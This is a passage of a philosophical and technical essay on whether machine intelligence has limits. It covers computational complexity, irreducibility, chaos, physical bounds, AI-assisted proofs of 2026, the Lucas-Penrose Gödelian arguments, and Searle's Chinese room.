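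Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, replied to Walsh in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) that a machine can be superintelligent without solving every problem, since there are plenty of solvable ones at every level of difficulty. That seems right. He also suggested that quantum computers would avoid most limits of this kind, which is doubtful. The best general quantum method for searching 2ⁿ possibilities takes about the square root of that number of steps, so the laboratory could handle twice as many drugs, but the growth would still be exponential. Aaronson keeps a warning at the top of his blog that quantum computers won't solve hard problems instantly by trying all the solutions in parallel.

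### Computational irreducibility

In *Can AI Solve Science?* (March 2024), the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram describes a different limit, based on simulation. His standard examples are cellular automata. One kind consists of a row of black and white cells and a fixed rule that sets each cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Applying the rule repeatedly produces a picture, one row at a time.

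Some cellular automaton rules allow shortcuts. Under the rule that a cell turns black if exactly one of its neighbours is black, a single black cell grows into a pattern that matches the odd numbers in Pascal's triangle, so a formula gives any cell in the billionth row without the rows in between. Other rules just as short produce rows that look random. Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if there is no faster way to find its outcome than to run it. He expects such processes to be everywhere in nature because of his principle of computational equivalence, an unproven hypothesis that nearly all systems that aren't obviously simple perform equally sophisticated computations. If he is right, neither scientists nor AIs have a general shortcut for predicting these processes.

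He also trained a neural network with 59 layers and about 800,000 parameters on 32 million runs of one cellular automaton, each 64 cells wide. Given the top half of a run, the network had to predict the bottom half. It did well where the pattern was simple, but on complicated patterns it was often vaguely right and wrong in the details, and each mistake made the next rows worse. A second network had similar trouble predicting the motion of three bodies under one another's gravity.

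The result comes from a network that was tiny even by the standards of 2024, when language models had hundreds of billions of parameters, and that could not write and run a program. An AI agent given the rule could simply apply it, as Wolfram acknowledges, though it would then be doing the full computation. He also wrote that he would not be surprised if later engineering dramatically improved on his results and perhaps changed his larger conclusions. More importantly, a network's failure to find a shortcut is weak evidence that there isn't one. The failure on the three-body problem, which Wolfram counts as evidence of irreducibility, could equally reflect the limits of that network.

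Irreducible systems still have predictable features. Wolfram argues that any such system contains infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", aspects that take little effort to predict, and that scientists have always worked within them. For example, nobody can follow every molecule of a gas, but short formulas describe its pressure and temperature.

Pockets may be all that anybody needs. Wolfram raises this objection himself and replies that people cannot always choose what to study, because nature forces some questions on them. Protein folding is one such question. Naam had used it as an example of a problem whose difficulty can grow exponentially, and physicists never found a practical way to compute folded shapes from first principles. Then neural networks, above all Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, learned to predict the shapes of many proteins well enough for biologists to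 use. Wolfram's explanation is that biologists want the general shape, not the position of every atom, and that the networks found regularities nobody had known about. He adds that the predictions are often worse for complicated proteins. Still, the problem turned out to have a large pocket, which nobody could have known in advance.

Wolfram thinks that reversing ageing might take an irreducible number of steps. He may be right, but an irreducible calculation can still be short enough to run. If the shortest route to a treatment takes a trillion steps of calculation, no intelligence can shorten it, but an ordinary laptop can finish it in an afternoon.

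### Chaos

Some predictions fail for lack of data. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz reran part of a weather simulation, typing in rounded numbers from a printout, and the simulated weather soon became completely different from the first run. In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow exponentially.

A simple system shows how. Take a number between 0 and 1, double it, drop any whole part, and repeat. Starting from 0.3 gives 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and then 0.6 again. Starting from 0.301 gives nearly the same numbers at first, but the gap doubles at every step, and by the eighth the two sequences have reached 0.8 and 0.056. Measuring the starting number a million times more precisely makes only about 20 more steps predictable, by the same arithmetic as in the drug search. Meteorologists usually put the limit of day-to-day weather forecasts at about two weeks. To forecast further,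 even a superintelligence with perfect equations would need more precise measurements than anyone can take.

The science writer Roger Highfield (2026) argues in *Digital machines can't even simulate simple chaos faithfully* that digital computers have a further problem. He draws on work by Peter Coveney, Bruce Boghosian and Hongyan Wang on a family of systems that includes the doubling one. A computer normally stores a number in a fixed number of binary digits, and each doubling shifts one out. On an ordinary laptop, the sequence from 0.3 therefore reaches 0 in fewer than 60 steps and stays there, although the true sequence never reaches 0. With other multipliers, the output can look plausible and still be significantly wrong. Highfield says that more digits will not fix this and concludes that we should not assume a digital machine can reproduce a mind.

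The error comes from keeping the number of digits fixed. A program that keeps one extra binary digit for every step gets the right answer for any number of steps, with modest computing resources, and one that stores 0.3 as the fraction 3/10 makes no error at all. No program can supply digits that nobody measured, but an analogue machine has the same difficulty, because heat and electrical noise disturb its starting state by far more than the missing digits would.

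Chaos also matters less to someone who can intervene. Gwern cites a remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, that people will predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones. A cardiologist can't forecast each beat of a failing heart but can fit a pacemaker. Chaos theory alone gives no reason to think ageing can't be controlled this way, but whether it can is a question for biologists.

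### Physical ceilings

A computer has to obey the laws of physics, however good its programs are. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each 16-bit arithmetic operation, roughly 250 million times Landauer's minimum for one bit. Each operation erases many bits, so the chip is closer to the minimum than this ratio suggests, but the gap is still very large. Landauer's minimum applies only to erasure, so a computer that erased almost nothing could in principle use even less energy.

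Physics allows computers to be much faster than today's. Quantum mechanics limits how quickly a system can change state, and the limit rises with the system's energy. In 2000 Seth Lloyd calculated that one kilogram of matter, with all its mass available as energy, could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵. Nobody knows how to build the machine Lloyd described, which would have to run at around a billion degrees.

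Yampolskiy argues that limits like these may be too remote to affect an intelligence explosion, and the figures support him. They also show that brute force would achieve little, and that doing more would require better algorithms. If scoring a drug combination took a single operation, an H100 could search every combination of 74 drugs in a year, and Lloyd's machine could do the same for 193. Trying every 256-bit encryption key would take Lloyd's machine about 500 million times the age of the universe.

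### What AI systems changed in 2026

Researchers mostly don't know how much better algorithms can get. Complexity theorists usually can't prove that a problem is hard, so they hypothesize that it is and work out what follows. Several of these hypotheses were disproved in October 2026.

The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. A textbook method takes about n² steps. For decades nobody improved on the exponent 2, and most experts came to believe that nobody could. They believed the same about the exponent 3 for all-pairs shortest paths, the problem of finding the shortest distance between every two points in a network. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted both hypotheses in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. Anthropic's Claude discovered the algorithm they used, and they simplified and strengthened it. The two researchers had earlier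 tried a similar approach with other algebraic identities, without success.

The exponents fell only from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995. For a list of a billion numbers, the new 3SUM exponent cuts the number of steps by less than 2%, before counting the extra work the more complicated method needs on each step. Halving the number of steps would require a list with more than 10^370 entries. The refutation has no practical effect, but it matters for judging the kind of evidence that supported the hypotheses. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch quotes a note he had written two years earlier on why he believed them. His reasons were that many people had tried and failed, and his own opinion. He now suggests 1.5 as a possible new limit for the 3SUM exponent, "at least until AI gives" something slightly lower.

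Gasarch also lists the exponential-time hypothesis as refuted. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a certain kind of logical formula. The hypothesis was that solving 3-SAT takes time that grows at least as fast as 2 to the power cn, where n is the number of variables and c is some fixed number above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes an OpenAI algorithm whose running time grows slightly more slowly than that. The algorithm does not improve on known methods for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into a formula creates too many variables. Fortnow expects that it will never beat the methods already used in practice for 3-SAT.

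Other results limited how fast algorithms can be. Multiplying two n × n tables of numbers, which computers do constantly, takes about n³ steps by the school method. By August 2026 the best known exponent was about 2.371, and in October OpenAI lowered it to 2.25. In late November, OpenAI proved that no method built from ordinary arithmetic can do better, as Gasarch reports in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026). He had not considered that somebody might prove 2.25 optimal. Methods that manipulate individual bits might still beat that exponent.

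The same reservation applies to the most celebrated of these results, VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic and OpenAI proved separately on 23 November. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. Both are sums of products, but the determinant subtracts some of the products, while the permanent adds them all. For the table with rows 1 2 3, 4 5 6 and 7 8 9, Gil (2026), in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, calculates a determinant of 0 and a permanent of 450. The subtractions allow so much cancellation that a computer can find the determinant of a large table quickly. The fastest known method for the permanent takes about 2ⁿ steps for a table with n rows.

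In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications is enough to compute the permanent. The two proofs establish this, though their lower bounds are far below 2ⁿ for a table with n rows. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives both. If the unstated constant in Anthropic's bound is 1, computing the permanent of a table with 1,000 rows takes at least about three million operations, while the best known method takes around 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

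Valiant's problem is an algebraic version of P versus NP, and theorists had long seen it as a warm-up. Solving it does not settle P versus NP. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that computers that work on bits may be much more powerful than ones restricted to arithmetic, and that the new technique cannot handle that extra power.

P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow wrote that he did not expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". He compared using language models on the problem to getting many cavemen to work together on reaching the moon. A reader replied that AI may soon do centuries' worth of mathematical research in months, and that Fortnow could hardly be so sure about a span of centuries. Fortnow had admitted in November that, less than five years earlier, he had not foreseen that AI would be finding proofs by now, which gives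 the reader's objection some support.

People rely on some questions staying out of reach, because most encryption depends on problems that attackers can't solve in time. If P = NP, a fast enough algorithm would break that encryption. Aaronson (2026), in *Every call*, describes P ≠ NP as necessary for such encryption but not sufficient, since a problem can be hard in the worst case and easy for the keys that people actually use. Outside encryption, settling whether P = NP might change very little. As Fortnow notes, P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to run, or the two could differ while existing programs go on solving the cases that people care about.

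## Mathematical arguments that human thought is not computation

Computationalism, the view that thinking is a form of computation, is false if people can do any thinking that no computer can do. Several writers claim to have proved that people can. The best-known arguments start from Gödel's incompleteness theorems, and a more recent one starts from the mathematics of complex systems. If any of these arguments is correct, no ordinary computer will fully match human intelligence, whatever its speed or software.

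### The Lucas argument

The British philosopher Lucas (1961) argued in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* that no machine can be an adequate model of the mind. He counted as a machine anything that follows a definite set of rules, even if it chooses at random between the moves those rules permit.

1. Suppose that some machine captures everything that a certain mathematician can establish in arithmetic.
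2. The machine has a limited number of starting assumptions and types of operation, so we can write them down as the axioms and rules of a formal system, F. The machine can produce a statement as true only if F proves it.
3. Gödel's method turns F into a statement of arithmetic, G, which in effect means "F does not prove this statement". If F is consistent, F does not prove G.
4. The mathematician follows Gödel's reasoning and sees that F does not prove G. Since that is what G means, the mathematician sees that G is true.
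5. The mathematician can therefore establish something that the machine cannot, so the machine did not capture the mathematician's abilities after all.
6. The same reasoning works against any other machine, so the mathematician is not a machine.

An engineer could add G to the machine's axioms, but Lucas correctly pointed out that this makes a different machine, with a new unprovable statement of its own. The same is true of a machine that keeps adding such statements forever by some rule, because the rule is part of the machine. Lucas compared the dispute to a game in which his opponent proposes a machine and he finds something it cannot do.

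The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), using Turing's theorem in place of Gödel's. Imagine a program called Checker that contains every method mathematicians have for establishing that a program runs forever. Checker takes the text of a program and stops if, and only if, it establishes that the program never stops when given its own text as input. Suppose that Checker is never wrong and is given its own text. If it stopped, it would have established that it never stops, and it would be wrong. So it runs forever and never establishes that it does. Yet we have just established that it runs forever, apparently by a method Checker lacks.

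### Knowing that the machine is consistent

Most critics attack step 4. Gödel proved only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that conditional statement as well as any mathematician can. The mathematician can prove more than F only by knowing that F is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, F cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent, and a mathematician whose reasoning F captured could not prove it either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* traces this objection to the logician Hartley Rogers and the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Penrose's argument about the Checker has the same weakness, since we know that the Checker runs forever only if we know that it is never wrong.

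Putnam also suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. In standard logic, a contradiction implies every statement, so an inconsistent system can prove G and Gödel's theorem does not limit it. Lucas replied that human inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies". People revise their beliefs when they notice a contradiction, whereas an inconsistent machine would accept any statement.

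But a contradiction can stay hidden for a long time. Lucas himself mentions naive set theory, which seemed to be common sense until logicians found a contradiction in it around 1900. The mathematicians who had relied on it did not assert that 1 = 2. They reasoned sensibly from inconsistent assumptions because they hadn't found the argument that leads from those assumptions to nonsense, and a machine could do the same.

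Lucas had two further defences. The first was that people can argue for their own consistency informally, from outside any formal system. He later cited Gerhard Gentzen's proof that ordinary arithmetic is consistent. But that proof relies on assumptions that go beyond ordinary arithmetic, which we would also have to trust, and a machine that started from the same assumptions could give the same proof. The second defence was that we must assume our own consistency if we are to think at all. Perhaps we must, but a machine could make the same assumption, and the assumption could be false even if we need it.

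### Knowing which machine you are

In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf pointed out that the mathematician has to know what F is to carry out step 4. A formal system that captured human reasoning might be so complicated that nobody could understand it. The argument would then show only that either no formal system captures all of human arithmetic, or one does and people cannot understand it.

Lucas replied that other mathematicians, and computers, could help him find the statement G for any system. They could certainly help him write it down, since Gödel's method is mechanical and needs only the text of the system. It is much harder to know that the system is consistent, which is the reason to believe G. Modern AI illustrates the difference between the two tasks. Nesterov (2026) observes in *Can AI truly prove anything?* that anybody can now train a neural network that beats a chess grandmaster,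 but no human can look at its tables of numbers and explain what insight into chess it uses. Its engineers have the complete program but still can't understand it well enough to say that it never goes wrong.

Even if neuroscientists discovered a mathematician's program by scanning her brain, this would not help Lucas, because the scan would give her new information. If she then proved something new, the fair comparison would be with a machine that had also received the scan results.

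### Making mistakes

Turing had answered this kind of argument before Lucas made it. He told the London Mathematical Society in 1947 that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". In 1950 he added that people often give wrong answers themselves, and that finding a question one machine gets wrong does not amount to beating all machines at once. Lucas dismissed this last point because he was trying to show only that minds are different from machines, not that they are better, and a single difference, however trivial, would be enough.

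The remaining point is about mistakes. Rogers had proposed a machine that adopts unproved statements, such as Goldbach's conjecture, and drops them if they lead to a contradiction. Mathematicians also work by trial and error, and such a machine is not confined to what its original axioms prove. Lucas thought its rules for adopting and dropping statements would still expose it to Gödel's method. He was partly right, because we can write a statement that means "this machine never permanently accepts this statement", and if everything the machine permanently accepts is true, then so is the statement. But to use this against the machine, the mathematician must know that everything it will ever permanently accept is true, which is much more than anyone knows about another person or themselves.

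In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley constructed a similar unprovable statement for a person, "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so the statement is true, and everybody else can say so. Nobody would conclude that Lucas has a different kind of mind, so an ability that one reasoner has and another lacks does not always reveal a deep difference between them.

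### Penrose's second argument

Penrose tried to avoid these difficulties in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, found two arguments in the book and considered the second much more interesting, though most readers had ignored it. The second argument no longer requires the mathematician to inspect a machine from outside and judge whether it is reliable.

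1. Suppose that my powers of reasoning are exactly those of some formal system F.
2. I know that I am sound, meaning that whatever I establish is true. So F is sound, and so is F′, which is F together with the assumption that I am F.
3. I therefore know that the Gödel statement for F′ is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove that statement.
5. But if I am F, then what I can work out under that assumption is just what F′ can prove. So F′ can prove the statement after all, which is a contradiction.
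6. Therefore I am not F, and the same goes for every other formal system.

Chalmers thinks step 2 is the weakest. The contradiction in step 5 depends on two assumptions, that I am a formal system and that I know I am sound. Penrose rejects the first, but the second leads to a contradiction on its own. An example is the sentence "I will never establish this sentence." If I establish it, it is false, which is impossible if I am sound. So I will never establish it, which means it is true, and I have apparently just established it. It is therefore at least as reasonable to reject the assumption that I know I am sound.

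There is also historical evidence against that claim. The computer scientist Drew McDermott cited Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ. Mathematicians accepted the proof for 11 years, until Percy Heawood found the error. Penrose replied that such mistakes are correctable, and that only "unassailable" truths count as the output of a mathematician's reasoning. McDermott found this idea far too vague, and it is hard to see how it helps. Kempe's proof presumably seemed unassailable in 1885. If "unassailable" is defined to exclude everything false, step 2 is true, but a mathematician could not be sure which of her beliefs qualified.

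Daryl McCullough, another reviewer, thought Penrose was partly right. *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis* (Sarma, 2006) quotes McCullough's conclusion that we cannot formalize our own reasoning and be absolutely certain that the result is consistent. McCullough takes this to be a limit on how well anybody can reason about their own reasoning, not a difference between people and computers. That seems the best account of what these arguments establish.

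### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel drew a weaker conclusion from his theorem in a 1951 lecture. He said that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", even within pure mathematics, or some problems about whole-number equations are absolutely unsolvable. He meant that no human mind could ever solve them by a proof from any axioms people might come to find evident.

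One of the two must hold because, if the mind does not surpass every machine, some machine can prove all the mathematics that people could ever establish. If that mathematics is consistent, the machine has a Gödel statement, which can be written as the claim that a particular equation has no solution in whole numbers. The claim is true, but the machine cannot prove it, so people can't either. Like Lucas, Gödel was thinking of an ideal mathematician with unlimited time. But his argument does not require knowing which machine the mind might be, or seeing that its Gödel statement is true, so the objections of Putnam and Benacerraf do not apply to it.

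Lucas later wrote that Gödel clearly thought the second possibility false, which would put Gödel on his side. But that was Gödel's conviction about mathematics, and his theorem does not prove it. Either possibility would limit the computability premise. If minds surpass every machine, computationalism is false. If some equations are absolutely unsolvable, people will never answer some mathematical questions, and neither will machines that reason only as people could. The second limit would probably matter little in practice, because an equation that encoded all of human reasoning would be enormous and nobody would have any other reason to solve it.

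### Looking for non-computable physics

Penrose's argument also depends on physics, because brains are physical. If a computer could simulate every process in the mathematician's brain, it could simulate her discovery that G is true. So if her thinking is not computable, some process in her brain must not be computable either. Penrose found no such process in established physics and concluded that physicists have yet to discover it.

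Penrose looked for a noncomputable process in quantum mechanics. A particle can be in a superposition, a combination of several states at once, but a measurement always finds it in one of them. The equation that describes how a superposition changes is computable, and standard theory treats the outcome of a measurement as random. Penrose proposed that gravity makes superpositions collapse without any measurement, and that the outcome is neither random nor computable. With the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff, he suggested that these collapses happen in microtubules, the protein tubes that give cells their shape.

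The main physical objection is decoherence. When a particle in a superposition interacts with its surroundings, the superposition spreads into them and its effects disappear. Engineers cool many quantum computers almost to absolute zero to delay this, but a brain is warm and wet. The physicist Stanley Klein objected in 1995 that the brain is too hot and its proteins too floppy for quantum effects to be easy to find. In 2000 Max Tegmark calculated that superpositions in the brain would last at most about 10⁻¹³ seconds, ten billion times too short to affect a neuron, which takes about a millisecond to fire. Hameroff and two colleagues disputed his assumptions and calculated a duration of 0.01 to 0.1 milliseconds. That is still too short, though they suggested ways cells might prolong it.

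Penrose and Hameroff also answered a critique by the philosophers Rick Grush and Patricia Churchland, calling it highly misleading and in some respects factually wrong. But even if they were right about microtubules, that would show only that the brain uses quantum effects. A quantum computer uses them too, and it can't compute anything that a Turing machine couldn't compute given enough time. Penrose's argument requires the collapse of the quantum state to be non-computable, and no experiment has found such a collapse.

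It is doubtful that the Gödelian argument could reveal anything about physics. In *Between The Motion And The Act*, the philosopher Maudlin (1995) leaves aside whether mathematical understanding is computation, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy he doubts that the argument bears on physics even if it is sound. One reason for doubt is David Boyer's 1983 observation that everything a person ever says or writes is finite, so some program would print all of it. Lucas replied that what matters is what a living person *could* do. That may be a fair answer about minds, but physicists can measure only what people actually do, and no finite record of a mathematician's work could show that a non-computable process produced it.

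Chalmers raised a different objection, that Penrose has replaced one mystery with another. It is as hard to see why a quantum process in a microtubule should give rise to an inner life as it is to see why a computation should.

Chalmers, defending the idea of an intelligence explosion, noted that a superintelligent machine need not be a computer. Lucas himself accepted that a complicated enough construction of valves and relays might one day have "a mind of its own". He would no longer have called it a machine, because nobody could predict its behaviour from its parts and their starting state.

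### Minds as complex systems

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith reach the more sweeping conclusion that the singularity is impossible because artificial general intelligence, meaning a single system with the full range of human intellectual abilities, is impossible. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out their argument in eight steps, summarized below.

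1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer a machine as intelligent as a human is to emulate the human "neurocognitive system" in software.
3. An emulation needs a mathematical model that predicts how the system will behave.
4. No mathematical model can predict the behaviour of a complex system well enough.
5. So nobody can engineer a machine as intelligent as a human, let alone a more intelligent one.

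Landgrebe and Smith argue for step 4 from the properties of complex systems and of human language. They say that what happens next in a complex system depends on more than what happened just before, and that averaging over time and space loses essential information. Statistical methods, including machine learning, need a stable source of data to learn from. They think human language has no such source, because each speaker keeps creating new meanings to suit the intentions of the moment.

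Rapaport, who worked at the same university as Smith, replies that they have claimed a mathematical impossibility without a mathematical proof. They write that complex systems do not meet the conditions for "any known type of mathematical model", which does not rule out types that have yet to be invented. He adds that a textbook they cite for their account of complex systems describes such systems as "algorithmic" and rejects the idea that they are incomprehensible.

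His better objection is to steps 2 and 3. AI researchers mostly want a machine that does what people do, by whatever means, and that requires neither a copy of a brain nor perfection. Landgrebe and Smith ask for self-driving cars with the reliability of a mathematical proof, but human drivers have never been that reliable, and a car that caused fewer serious accidents than people do would be an improvement.

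Another problem with step 3 is that having a mind is different from being able to predict one. People can't predict exactly what a friend, or even they themselves, will say at dinner, but they can still hold a conversation. A machine would likewise have to respond sensibly to what people say, without having to predict it. Highfield, whose argument from chaos is close to Landgrebe and Smith's, also cites Turing's theorem as a reason to doubt that digital computers can reproduce everything a brain does, but people have no solution to the halting problem either.

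Landgrebe and Smith also wrote that mastery of language is both necessary and sufficient for artificial general intelligence, and that nobody could sample adequate data to train a machine to master it. Language models trained on samples of text have since learned to converse fluently on almost any subject. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that fluent conversation isn't mastery, but they would then need to say what a master of language can do that these models can't.

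Their argument has more force against whole brain emulation, the plan to run a detailed copy of someone's brain on a computer. As Rapaport notes, there is no generic brain, so any emulation has to copy a particular person's. If Kurzweil wants people to survive as software, the software has to be like them as well as intelligent. It is unclear how exact the copy would need to be. A small difference in someone's morning can change what she thinks all day without making her a different person, so a copy might not have to match every thought.

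### Who has to prove what

Rapaport replies to all these arguments that only a logical or mathematical proof could show that some part of thinking is not computable, and that no such proof has won acceptance. He therefore concludes that "there is no logical reason to think that AI won't eventually match human intelligence". He does not claim that AI will succeed, and he leaves physical limits aside.

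The burden of proof rightly falls on anyone who says that machine minds are impossible. A task can be shown to be computable by writing one program that does it, but showing that it isn't computable requires ruling out every possible program. A list of failed attempts is therefore not enough, because it leaves out the programs that nobody has thought of.

But defenders of the singularity thesis also bear a burden of proof, because they make a positive claim. The lack of a disproof is weak evidence for a claim, as complexity theorists learned in October 2026 when hypotheses that had survived for decades turned out to be false. The founders of AI were clearer about this than some of their successors. Their 1955 proposal called it a "conjecture" that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence.

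Rapaport may also be wrong that only a logical argument could settle the matter, because whether brains rely on a non-computable process is partly an empirical question. If physicists found good evidence of such a process in neurons, and biologists showed that people could not reason without it, many scientists would give up computationalism, though they would still need mathematics to explain what "non-computable" meant. No such evidence exists at present. Computers can do a growing number of intellectual tasks, which supports computationalism about those tasks but is weaker evidence about whether a machine that does them has a mind.

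### What machine proofs change

AI contributed to the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so anybody who predicted that computers would never contribute to deep mathematics was wrong. Mathematics was supposed to show the difference between people and computers. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks that people will remember the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in perhaps the hardest mental pursuit. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, doubts that the AI could have done it alone and stresses that the mathematician Levent Alpöge guided the work for months, which affects who gets the credit but not whether AI contributed.

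Lucas wrote in 1961 that machines might outdo human minds in nearly every respect, and claimed only that each machine would have one truth it could not produce. The Riemann hypothesis is not such a truth for a machine that works in Lean, because Lean's axioms turned out to be enough to prove it.

A system that accepts a statement only when Lean has checked a proof is a good example of the machine in Lucas's argument. If Lean's axioms are consistent, the system can never prove that they are. Mathematicians believe the axioms are consistent, partly because people have worked with similar ones for decades without finding a contradiction. But a language model can give the same reasons in plain English and reach the same conclusion. Lucas could answer that the model is a second machine with its own unprovable statement. However, to see that this statement is true, someone would have to know that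 the model never makes mistakes, and it often does. Mathematicians are in much the same position as the model, because they can't guarantee that all their own reasoning is correct either.

Each new success by a computer threatens Penrose's position more than Lucas's, because Penrose holds that a computer without understanding could not even imitate everything that a person with understanding does. Such successes leave less room for the failure he expects, but they cannot refute him outright, because he never said which theorem would be too hard. In a conversation recorded in 2024 and posted in November 2026 as FQxI's *Are Quantum & Consciousness Connected?*, he still maintained that consciousness goes beyond computable physics. He does not appear to have responded publicly to the proofs of 2026.

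In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede defend human mathematics without using Gödel. They argue that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and that it must give them insight. By that standard, the Lean code for the Riemann hypothesis is not yet a proof, even if every line is correct, because no human has understood it. Their argument is about what mathematicians want from a proof. It would apply equally to an unreadable proof written by a person, and it gives no reason to think a computer could not write a readable one.

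## Thought experiments about understanding and experience

Lucas and Penrose looked for something that people can do and computers can't. The American philosopher John Searle accepted that a computer might one day say everything a person can, but argued that it would still understand nothing. If he is right, computationalism is false even if computers can perform every task that people can.

### The Chinese room

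In the 1970s, Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one such story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Such a program could answer that he didn't eat the hamburger, although this isn't in the story. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued against "strong AI", his name for the view that a computer with the right program literally understands such a story.

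1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a locked room with a book of rules in English. The rules specify which Chinese characters to write in response to which others, and identify the characters only by their shapes.
2. People outside pass in a story and some questions, all in Chinese. Searle follows the rules and passes characters back.
3. Unknown to him, these characters are answers to the questions. The rules are so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.
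4. Searle still doesn't understand a word of Chinese, or know that the story is about a hamburger.
5. He has done everything that a computer running the program would do. So running a program is not enough to produce understanding.

Searle argued that a program responds only to the shapes of symbols, and that shapes alone don't give symbols meaning. But he regarded the brain as a machine that thinks, and said that something made of other materials might think too if it had the same causal powers.

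Searle had presented the argument at several universities, and he published the objections he heard there with his answers. According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of a system, like the processor in a computer, and the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. He answered that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the whole system and still not know what the Chinese word for hamburger meant.

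The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a rejoinder to that answer by the philosopher David Cole, who imagines asking the room, in Chinese, how tall it is and what it had for breakfast. The replies would not give Searle's height or his breakfast, because they come from the program and its data. If anybody understands the questions, it is a second mind that shares Searle's head, and his own ignorance of Chinese is no evidence against it. Searle found this absurd because he thought it would commit his critics to minds in stomachs, which can also be described as processing information. But a stomach, unlike the room, can't hold a conversation. Cole's rejoinder exposes a gap in Searle's argument, though it does not show that the second mind exists.

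The robot reply is that the room lacks understanding because it has no contact with hamburgers, and that a computer inside a robot that could see, walk and eat would have symbols connected to real things. Searle answered that the robot's camera would only send the man in the room more symbols, and that he could move the robot's legs without knowing it had any. Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who helped develop computationalism, agreed that running a program is not enough for understanding. But he objected that having a man shuffle symbols may be the wrong way to connect them to the world, and that another way might work.

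The brain simulator reply replaces the rule book with a program that imitates every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain as she reads the story. Searle imagined a man running this program by opening and closing valves in a vast set of water pipes, with one pipe connection for each connection between her neurons. The system gives the right answers, but it seems obvious to Searle that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. Kurzweil replied that the same reasoning would count against brains, because the chemicals that pass between neurons are meaningless in themselves. His reply is fair, because brains do understand, even though that seems odd when we look at their parts. That it seems odd for pipes to understand is therefore weak evidence that they couldn't.

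No program came close to passing for a native speaker when Searle wrote, but his argument assumed one that could, so the fluent Chinese of today's language models doesn't refute it. Asking the models whether they understand doesn't help either, because a system trained on human writing might well both claim and deny understanding whether or not it had any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in 2024 ChatGPT first said it understood English words and then, when asked about Searle, said it didn't truly understand meaning.

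### Simulated storms and simulated sums

Searle accused his opponents of confusing a simulation of a process with the process itself. A computer model of a rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet, so he saw no reason to expect a computer model of understanding to understand.

For some processes, however, an accurate simulation is the real thing. A commenter on *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a laptop simulating a pocket calculator. If somebody enters 12 × 12, the 144 that appears is as good as the calculator's own. Rapaport similarly argues that a program that composes in the style of Bach really does write music, even if the music is bad.

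Chalmers distinguishes simulating a property from having it by asking whether the property depends only on how a system's parts affect one another. Multiplication does, so gears, beads and transistors can all multiply, but rain also has to be made of water. It is not clear whether an artificial heart, which contains no muscle but pumps real blood, is a simulation of a heart or a real one.

The storm example can't settle whether understanding is more like rain or more like multiplication. Searle wrote that even his desk adding machine had "calculating capacities, but no intentionality", by which he meant that its states were not about anything. He would accept the machine's answer of 144 but deny that it knew what the number meant. An engineer who needs the number can use it anyway. Similarly, a simulated chemist might find the formula for a real drug, even though a simulated drug cures nobody.

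### Skills that nobody can put into rules

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and later Searle's colleague at Berkeley, doubted that computers would even behave intelligently. From 1965 he argued that AI researchers were wrong to assume that intelligence consists of applying rules to facts. A rule such as "keep a safe distance from the car in front" needs further rules for ice, fog and drivers who brake nervously, and each of those needs rules about when it applies. In his view, people avoid this regress because they are already in a situation, with a body that can be hurt and somewhere to go, so they notice what is relevant.

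Dreyfus thought that beginners follow rules but experts stop using them. He and his brother Stuart cited US Air Force instructors who taught new pilots to scan the cockpit instruments in a fixed order. Psychologists who tracked the instructors' eye movements found that the instructors didn't follow that order themselves.

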